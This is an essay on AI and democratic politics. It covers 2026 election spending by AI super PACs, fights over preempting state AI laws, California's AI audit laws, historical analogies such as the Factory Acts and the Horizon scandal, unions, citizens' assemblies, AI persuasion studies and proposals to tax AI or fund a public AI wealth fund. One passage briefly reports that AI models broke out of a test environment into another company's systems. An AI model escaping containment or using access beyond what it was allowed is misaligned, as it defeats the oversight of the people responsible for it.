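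Although 41 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, this is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent much of its money on safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They spent $21.3 million on a single congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Brockman then abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

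Leading the Future did worse in its biggest competitive race of the general election. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks that anger over data centres helped the Democrats. Democrats did well generally that year, so nobody can say how many seats they won because of AI.

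Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

Still, a lobby can block a law even if the candidates it backs lose. A bill on AI needs 60 votes to get past a minority determined to stop it in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Leading the Future would need to keep 41 senators on its side to block a bill, whereas Public First has to win over 60, along with the House and probably the president, to pass one.

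### The attempt to override state AI laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so most of its AI rules come from the states. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by the trade group CCIA's count, and technology companies have a reasonable complaint that a small company may struggle to follow them all. CCIA also claims that overriding these laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and nearly all of it is tax revenue from growth CCIA expects if companies adopt AI faster.

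In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump tried to achieve much of what the moratorium would have done through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law overriding state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

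A president cannot repeal a state law, but a lawsuit and a threat to funding can pressure a state. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the Colorado law that Polis had signed two years earlier, saying it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* explains that the law banned discrimination but exempted AI that companies used to increase diversity, and the department claimed that this exemption violated equal protection. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a weaker replacement. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit probably contributed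 to the change, but Polis had never liked the old law and might have replaced it anyway.

Other states passed AI laws despite industry opposition. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked him to veto it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a union federation's bill to stop employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, despite opposition from the main business lobby, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

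The effort in Congress has also changed direction. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their July bill would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. After the election, Trahan published a plan to make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Three days later, the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

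The industry has therefore lost most of the open votes on this question. It did better in Colorado, where the decisive pressure may have come from a lawsuit that no judge decided.

### When a company supports its own regulation

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits starting in 2029, and sets rules on auditors' independence. SB 813 lets the state give a designation to auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. OpenAI said it supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

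A company may support a law because it knows the risks and wants protection from less careful rivals, or because the law suits its business. Its support is not enough to show regulatory capture under the standard Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), although many people would call the second case capture. Someone who alleges capture should be able to say what the public interest required, and to show that the policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately caused the move.

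In the 2025 version of SB 813, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. That change favours people who sue. But the legislature also dropped a plan, still in the bill in June, for a state commission to publish safety standards for AI systems, which probably suited developers.

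The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists AI safety groups as supporters of the June version and technology trade associations as opponents. This split also does not fit a simple story of capture. BSA, one of the trade associations, wanted California to rely on international standards.

Whether a company supports a law may depend on what the law would cost it and its rivals. If every developer had to buy a $2 million audit, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 20%. The large company might then support the law to keep competitors out. SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit, so this is not a good explanation for OpenAI's support. But a law that requires so little is easy to support, so we can infer little from OpenAI's position about how it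 would react to a stricter one.

Anthropic has asked for more than California requires. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the law should require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block a release. Such a law would limit Anthropic's own freedom, which makes the request more convincing, but it could also hurt rivals that have invested less in testing.

The next stage should be more revealing. Soon after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to study whether to place auditors inside AI companies and require a "kill switch" that the government could verify, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that supported these measures publicly and did not try to weaken them privately would have a much better claim to be acting on what it knows. Outsiders could check its conduct against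 lobbying records and successive drafts of any resulting bill.

### Did democracies leave economic power alone?

Some theorists think all of this is marginal, because democracies never gave voters much control over owners. In *Democracy Against Capitalism* (1995), the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood argued that a feudal lord's economic power depended on his political privileges, whereas an employer's power comes from property and contracts. States could therefore give workers the vote without giving them any control over the factory. Some founders of modern democracies intended to protect property from voters. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that a large republic would make "improper or wicked" projects less likely, including "an equal division of property."

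Veitch argues, more pessimistically, that autonomous AI is starting to escape the law entirely, because software has no legal personality and does not fear punishment. That does not seem to follow, since courts held the Michigan and Australian governments responsible for what their software did without asking what the software intended. His argument is stronger for AI agents that run on decentralised networks with no identifiable owner, but most AI that affects people today has an owner they can sue.

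The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave a more hopeful account in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He thought a society that left people's work, land and money entirely to the market would destroy itself. So as markets spread in the nineteenth century, people pushed back with factory laws, unions, tariffs and public health rules. Polanyi called this the "double movement". In his account, the pressure came from many classes, since markets threatened landowners and some businesses as well as workers. He did not think the result was always democratic, and he saw fascism as one response to the failure of the market economy.

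### How Britain limited factory hours

The British Factory Acts are a good test of both views, because the reformers faced rich opponents and most of the people they wanted to protect could not vote. In the early nineteenth century, children in textile mills often worked twelve hours a day or more. Parliament limited the hours of some of these children in 1802 and 1819, but it left enforcement to local magistrates and volunteers, and mill owners mostly ignored the limits.

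In 1830 Richard Oastler, who managed a Yorkshire estate, wrote to a Leeds newspaper comparing child labour in the mills to slavery. Workers set up committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and in 1832 a parliamentary committee heard them describe beatings and injuries. Mill owners complained that the hearings were one-sided. Parliament agreed by one vote to hold another inquiry, which recommended protecting children but not adults.

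The resulting Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. Children aged 9 to 12 could work at most 48 hours a week, and those aged 13 to 17 at most 69. The Act also provided four paid inspectors for several thousand mills. England had no civil registration of births until 1837, so doctors had to guess children's ages from their height or teeth. Some magistrates owned mills or were friends with people who did, and fines were often small.

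Mill owners also had an advantage in expertise. After talking to manufacturers in Manchester, the economist Nassau Senior claimed in 1837 that a mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the day, so cutting one hour would leave it with none. To see his mistake, suppose a mill works 23 half-hours a day and spins £5 of yarn in each, which it sells for £115 in total. It spends £60 on cotton and £45 on everything else, which leaves £10. By Senior's reasoning, stopping an hour earlier loses £10 of sales and therefore all the profit. But the mill would also need less cotton. That saves about £5.20, which remains as profit even if the mill saves nothing on wages. The owners had reason to dislike the reform, but it would not have ruined them.

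The ten-hour limit for women and teenagers passed in 1847. Only about one man in five could vote in England and Wales, and few voters worked in mills, so the campaigners needed allies. These included clergymen, doctors and a few manufacturers, one of whom, John Fielden, brought in the bill. Many landowners also voted for it. They were angry with the manufacturers, whose campaign to end the tariffs on imported grain had succeeded the year before. A slump had already put many mills on short hours, which made it harder to argue that shorter hours would be a disaster.

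Employers then got around the law by having women and teenagers work in relays, with breaks at different times across a long day, so that an inspector could not tell how long anyone had worked. In 1850 a court ruled that this was legal. Parliament stopped it the same year by fixing when the working day began and ended, but in return it allowed ten and a half hours on weekdays. It closed the same loophole for younger children in 1853, 23 years after Oastler wrote his letter.

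Historians disagree about how much the Acts achieved. Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that new technology and rising family incomes did more than the Acts to reduce child labour in the long run. Howard Marvel, in *Factory Regulation* (1977), thought the 1833 Act suited owners of large steam-powered mills, because their water-powered rivals needed long hours to make up for days when the river was low. If he is right, self-interest helped to pass a law that also protected children. That is one reason not to reject California's audit laws merely because OpenAI likes them.

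The feared loss of investment did not happen on any large scale. British mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850, although the industry might have grown even faster without the law. Owners kept their mills, as one would expect from Wood's argument. Parliament did not limit men's hours directly, but many men got a shorter day because the mills could not easily run without the women and teenagers who worked beside them.

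The Factory Acts support Polanyi's view that a society can limit powerful owners before most workers have the vote. But reform depended on a quarrel between two powerful groups, landowners and mill owners, and many landowners lost little when mills had to close earlier. The AI industry has a similar quarrel between donors to Leading the Future and donors to Public First, but it is narrower because both sides include people who expect to make money from AI.

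## How citizens and workers organise

People harmed by software have often never met one another, and each may think the problem is theirs alone. By contrast, the workers who campaigned for a ten-hour day in British mills knew they shared a grievance because they worked side by side.

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey argued that people affected by actions they had no part in share an interest in controlling the effects, but become a public only when they recognise the problem and act on it together. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han apply this idea to AI in *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025). They think research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to collecting individual opinions. They would rather study lasting groups such as parties and movements, in which people work out what they want as well as fight for it.

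One example comes from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022), about the formula that decides which American patients get a donated kidney. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate over a new formula at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families. An early proposal favoured patients who would gain the most years of life, who tended to be younger, and older patients objected. Reaching a compromise took a decade. Not everyone was happy with it, but most of those involved could accept it.

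The kidney patients knew that a formula would affect them and could argue about it before it took effect. Most people harmed by an algorithm have neither advantage.

### Why one refusal looks like bad luck

Suppose a benefit office's software wrongly refuses 2% of claims, and a faulty update raises this to 10%. A woman who gets a wrongful refusal sees only her own letter, which could have come from either version. If 200 claimants compared their letters, they would find about 20 wrongful refusals, compared with about 4 before the update, and somebody would ask what had changed. But claimants don't know who the others are, the office can't give out names, and some may be too ashamed to share a letter that accuses them of fraud.

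Victims who find each other can show that a fault exists and describe it, but they can't tell from their own cases how common it is. Their group attracts people with complaints, so 20 members with the same story could come from 200 claimants or from 200,000. To work out how common the fault is, somebody needs records of the people who didn't complain.

### How the subpostmasters found one another

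The Post Office told many British subpostmasters whose Horizon accounts showed false shortfalls that nobody else was having trouble. Alan Bates, who lost his branch in North Wales in 2003, did not believe this and set up a website to look for others. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published an investigation by Rebecca Thomson in which seven subpostmasters told similar stories. Later that year, Bates and others met in a Warwickshire village hall and formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance.

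Some members of parliament had heard the same story from their constituents. In 2012, under pressure from these members, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. Unlike Bates, the accountants could compare cases and ask for internal files. They reported software defects and criticised how the Post Office had investigated shortfalls. The Post Office ended their work in 2015.

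Bates and 554 others then sued, with money from a company that funds lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. In December 2019 the Post Office settled for £57.75 million, and days later the High Court published its ruling that Horizon had contained bugs. Legal and funding costs took about four fifths of the settlement, leaving the claimants an average of just over £20,000 each. Parliament and later governments had to provide the rest of the redress.

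The subpostmasters succeeded, but it took ten years from the article to the judgment. They had some advantages over most benefit claimants. They ran businesses, they all used one system whose name people could search for, and their trade had a press that took an interest in computers.

### Bargaining over AI

Workers with a union are already organised when harm occurs. In collective bargaining, the union negotiates pay and conditions for all its members, who can strike if the employer refuses its terms. The resulting contract binds the employer without the need for a new law.

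The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days from May 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio cannot count AI as a writer or treat its text as source material. Writers usually earn less for rewriting or adapting something than for an original script, so without this rule a studio could have had a chatbot produce a poor first draft and paid a person the lower rate to fix it. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot make them use it and must tell them if material it gives them came from AI.

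The contract did not settle whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts. The Guild only reserved the right to object. In a December 2024 letter, it urged the studios to sue AI developers, and the following June Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney. The studios had their own reasons to sue, so the Guild's letter may have made little difference.

The agreement also could not guarantee that studios would hire writers. By the Guild's count, television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season. AI was probably not an important cause, because streaming companies were cutting back and the strike had stopped production. But a rule about what counts as a first draft only helps writers who have jobs. The disclosure rule is also hard to check, because an executive can paste a chatbot's outline into an email without saying where it came from.

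Video game performers reached an agreement in July 2025, after a strike of almost 11 months. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won an immediate pay rise of just over 15% and a rule that companies need a performer's informed consent to make and use a digital replica, such as a copy of her voice. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing new dialogue with strikers' voices, and a strike would cost it much less.

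This seems the cleverest of these terms, because it protects the performers' ability to bargain next time. But it probably protects them less against a company that creates a voice resembling nobody in particular. Most people have no such contract, since only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. Benefit claimants and tenants have no employer to bargain with over the software that affects them.

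### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter to the US government. It came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). By September it had more than 1,300 (Fortune, 2026).

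The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to slow automated AI development across all the leading companies. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause.

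They turned to the government because a less careful rival may overtake a company that slows down alone. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, US competition law could treat the agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm therefore thinks companies may need Congress to create an exemption.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so this was not a dispute between workers and management. The day after the letter was published, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns, though the security incidents alone would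 have justified a pause.

Binding rules have not followed. The White House accord of September was voluntary, and a former leader of OpenAI's safety team told the Los Angeles Times, in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), that it was "no substitute for hard law". On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train the next one. Anthropic had put off training its own next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But according to an Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject.

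On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee meeting by the end of January. These deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise, but neither commitment requires a company to slow down.

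The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help and made no threats. In November 2023, by contrast, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days. AI researchers are among the few workers who could still stop an AI company by walking out, at least until AI can do their research. Acting together is risky for them, and speaking out alone may be riskier. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and complained that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work.

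### Citizens' assemblies, step by step

People without a union or special skills can still take part in a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to advise on a public question. Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best-known one that led to a change in the law.

**Selection.** Organisers invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population. Suppose they invite 4,000 graduates, of whom 6% accept, and 6,000 other people, of whom 2% accept. Two thirds of the 360 volunteers are graduates, although only 40% of those invited were. The organisers can correct this by selecting 40 graduates and 60 others for an assembly of 100, but they cannot correct for traits they did not record, such as whether someone enjoys meetings. The Irish assembly had 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy.

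From November 2016 to April 2017, the members spent five weekends on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. They could also read thousands of submissions from the public.

**Discussion.** The members talked at small tables, each with a facilitator who made sure that confident speakers did not take over.

**Recommendation.** They voted by secret ballot, and 64% supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, mostly with a time limit.

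A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban, and a new law took effect the following January.

The assembly was only one cause of this. Women's groups had campaigned for decades, and only a referendum could change the constitution, so advice on what the public might accept was useful to politicians.

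France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate had less success. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals in 2020, after President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass them on "without filter". One was to delay 5G mobile networks until experts had assessed their effects on health and the climate. Macron mocked opponents of 5G by comparing them to the Amish, and the government still sold the frequencies that autumn. Parliament adopted weaker versions of some other proposals. The members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it treated their work.

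Farrell and Han regard the French assemblies as a failure and think the reason applies to assemblies in general. An assembly breaks up after it reports, so it cannot vote anyone out or call a strike. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell writes that many people in AI would prefer democracy without politics. He and Han contrast assemblies with ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Muslim centres, churches and 500 childcare centres. ISAIAH's members disagreed sharply about abortion when the Supreme Court ended the national right to it in 2022, but they stayed together because their leaders had spent years meeting and bargaining with one another. In 2023 they helped pass a large package of social laws through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

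The contrast is a little unfair to assemblies, since Ireland's worked and most coalitions fail. But the criticism suggests how to design assemblies. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a permanent citizens' council that chooses topics for new assemblies and follows up their recommendations. The region's parliament has to discuss those recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them.

Online deliberation uses the same steps with more people and less travel. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages about fraudulent advertisements to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It then selected about 450 volunteers to discuss the problem in small groups by video, using software that managed whose turn it was to speak. A law passed that summer requires large platforms to verify advertisers. Fraud was already a major political issue in Taiwan, so the government might have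 acted anyway.

### The Habermas Machine

Facilitators are expensive, and writing a statement that a divided group will accept is difficult. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could write such statements. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

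Each person in a small group first wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model then drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used these rankings in a simulated election to choose one. The group wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the model revised it.

In all, 5,734 people in Britain took part in the research. Participants preferred the model's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers got similar results in an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to represent the population.

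The margin was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a cash incentive, not professionals. The participants never talked to one another and, unlike the kidney patients, had nothing to gain or lose. The system did not check their facts. Farrell and Han nonetheless call it "something genuinely new" and suggest trying it inside groups with real interests at stake.

Later research has been less encouraging about wider use. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. When 18 language models were tested on summarising opinions from DeliberationBank (2025), a collection from 3,000 people, they tended to give too little space to minority positions.

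The political scientist Daniel Berliner has a related objection. Governments often consult the public to learn something they do not know, and a summary of the main themes is likely to leave out points that are new or rare. Suppose 10,000 parents comment on a plan to check child benefit against travel records, and only three mention that the data omits ferries. Those three comments may be the most useful. An office could ask a model to list unusual points as well as common ones, but the office would then have to sort the insights from the mistakes.

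AI may be more useful earlier, when people are working out what to say. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Sharoff to help people turn everyday experience into the kind of argument that officials recognise. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) similarly defends using language models in informal public debate, but argues for keeping them well away from formal democratic decisions, where people with competing interests need a fair and transparent procedure.

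### Persuasion at scale

Informal debate is also at risk, because whoever pays for an AI system can use it to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

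In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

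AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling them apart.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect, and the effect on donations had disappeared. This suggests that a single conversation has little lasting effect, but a campaign could hold its conversations in the week before an election. A million 14-minute chats would keep about 120 people busy full-time for a year, whereas AI could hold them in a day. The campaign would still have to get a million people to chat for that long, which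 the researchers paid their participants to do.

Hackenburg and colleagues think this could favour groups that are already rich, or the developers, who decide which positions their models can be used to promote. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists. A tenants' group that could never afford canvassers might gain more from AI than a party that already employs hundreds. But persuading people one at a time does not make them a public. Farrell and Han warn that a campaign that sends each group of voters a different message may win the election but leave those groups with no reason to support one another afterwards.

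### Cheap checks on politicians

The economist Lionel Page makes the best case for optimism in *AI and democracy* (2026). Checking a politician's claim, or comparing it with what she said three years ago, takes time and skill that most voters don't have. If an AI agent could do it in seconds, politicians would have more reason to avoid dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false.

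They gained about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so any advantage from AI would have to come from more people checking. Page's other example may be stronger, because it involves work that hardly anyone would do by hand. In 2016, activists in Brazil started Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, checks the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones. Rosie gives journalists and voters the comparison across many cases that Bates and his fellow subpostmasters long lacked, though someone still has to pursue the claims it finds.

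Page's hope depends on AI agents serving their users, and on companies having little power to slant the answers. Otherwise, he writes, a government could use AI to assign a watcher to everyone, at a fraction of the cost of East Germany's secret police, the Stasi. Towards the end, the Stasi had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Under AI surveillance of everyone, a group like the subpostmasters' would be very hard to start, because its first members have to write to strangers about the institution they accuse.

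## Sharing ownership and income

Unions and campaign groups mostly bargain over the rules of systems that other people own. Another approach is to give the public a share of the income from those systems, or of the systems themselves. A tenant who owned shares in her landlord's pricing software would get back a little of the extra rent she pays because of it, but she would still have no say over what the software recommended.

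### Income, ownership and control

A policy can share income, ownership or control, which here means votes or vetoes over what a system does. A pensioner may get income from taxes on companies she owns no part of. Someone with non-voting shares owns part of a company but has no vote on how it is run. The American government got control without income when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025. Its "golden share" lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters but pays no dividend.

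### Taxing AI

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put payroll taxes at 36% of revenue and individual income taxes at 49%, with about four fifths of income tax revenue coming from wages and retirement income.

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, warns that the economy could grow while the tax base shrinks. Suppose a government taxes wages at 25% and income from capital at 10%. If wages are 60 and capital income is 40, it collects 15 + 4 = 19. If AI raises total income by a fifth, to 120, but wages fall to 45 and capital income rises to 75, it collects slightly less, 11.25 + 7.5 = 18.75.

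A higher tax on capital would fill the gap but could discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax what people consume. They accept a tax on a household's chatbot subscription, but they compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would also exempt AI that companies use in production, since a tax at each stage would build up in the final price. This would exempt employers who replace staff with software, the case many supporters of AI taxes care about most. A general sales tax would still raise some revenue from those employers' products, but it would not discourage the layoffs.

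They also favour taxing rents, meaning profits above what investors need to go ahead. Suppose investors will put up $1,000 for a return of $50 a year. If the project earns $120 a year, the government can take half of the extra $70 and the project will still go ahead. A 50% tax on the whole profit would stop a project that earns $80, because it would leave investors only $40. But it is hard for the government to know that investors need $50. In a risky industry, they may need much more from successful projects to make up for the failures.

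Several American politicians have proposed narrower taxes. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax the tokens (pieces of text) that language models process. The money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centres.

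An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* points out that a token is hard to define. Developers divide text in different ways, so the same document may count as 1,000 tokens in one model and 1,300 in another. Prices also change fast. A million tokens at GPT-3.5's level of performance cost $20 in 2022 and $0.07 two years later, so a fee of five cents per million tokens would have added 0.25% to the first price and 71% to the second. Charging a percentage of revenue instead avoids both problems.

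In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that politicians are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. That seems fair, since a tax meant to pay for pensions should raise steady revenue, whereas one meant to prevent layoffs works best if it raises hardly any. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu opposes taxes designed for extreme AI scenarios and favors a shift to consumption taxes regardless of how AI develops.

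### What a fund that owns a tenth would pay

Instead of taxing owners, a government can become one. Suppose a country's capital is worth four times its national income, and a public fund owns 10% of that capital and earns 5% a year on it. The fund receives:

10% × 4 × 5% = 2% of national income

If national income is $80,000 per person, roughly the American level, this pays everyone $1,600 a year. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, would need a much bigger fund:

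| Payment per person | Share of national income | Share of all capital the fund would need |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600 a year | 2% | 10% |
| $500 a month | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| $1,000 a month | 15% | 75% |

Even these figures overstate what the fund can keep paying out. If it pays out everything it earns while the economy grows by 2% a year, its share of the country's capital shrinks. To keep its 10% share, it has to reinvest two percentage points of its 5% return, which leaves 1.2% of national income, or $960 per person, to pay out.

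AI could raise the fund's payout by increasing capital's share of national income. If that share is 20%, a fund that owns a tenth of all capital receives 2% of national income. If the share rose to 60%, the fund would receive 6%. The best argument for owning shares early is that the fund would pay more as wages became a smaller part of national income.

Taxes could pay for a basic income without any fund. The burden would be smaller than the table suggests, because most people would both pay the tax and receive the basic income. With a 15% tax on all income and a payment of $12,000, someone who earns $40,000 pays $6,000 in tax and ends up $6,000 ahead. Someone who earns $80,000 breaks even, and someone who earns $200,000 loses $18,000. The cost is partly these net losses to higher earners and partly the effect of the 15-point tax increase on people's willingness to work and invest.

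The payment itself seems to reduce work a little. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied 1,000 low-income Americans who got $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that got $50 a month. Nobody in the experiment had to pay the higher taxes that a national scheme would need.

### Alaska and Norway

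Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund holds $91 billion and the 2026 dividend is $1,200, according to Fortune (2026). Since 2018, state law has limited withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's recent average value. Five percent of $91 billion would be more than $6,000 for each of about 740,000 residents, so the dividend is only about a fifth of that amount. Most of the rest pays for the state government.

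Norway's sovereign wealth fund, set up in 1990, holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. That is about four times the country's yearly output, compared with 0.4 times national income for the hypothetical fund above. The finance ministry sets the fund's mandate under rules that parliament approves, and a division of the central bank invests the money abroad. Governments are supposed to spend only the expected long-run return, currently 3%, or about $11,700 per citizen. They spend it through the ordinary budget instead of sending cheques. Norwegians therefore share the income mainly through public services and influence the fund only through elections.

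Both funds took decades to build from oil that the public already owned. An AI fund has to get its shares from somebody.

### Half the shares, or a twentieth

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that large AI companies would pay in shares. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue new shares to a public fund until it owned half of each company. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 and get nothing in return, so each existing share would lose about half its value.

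Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5% payout could give everyone more than $1,000 a year. The source of that cash is unclear. Many AI companies lose money or pay tiny dividends. If dividends came to 1% of the shares' value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, but the payout would cost $350 billion. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares, but the fund would probably have to sell some to cover the difference, gradually giving up the ownership that the bill is meant to secure.

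Owners may also challenge the bill under the Constitution, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes. Supporters writing for the LPE Project reply that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But Maryland took a tenth of the empty shells, which is very different from taking half the votes in a company.

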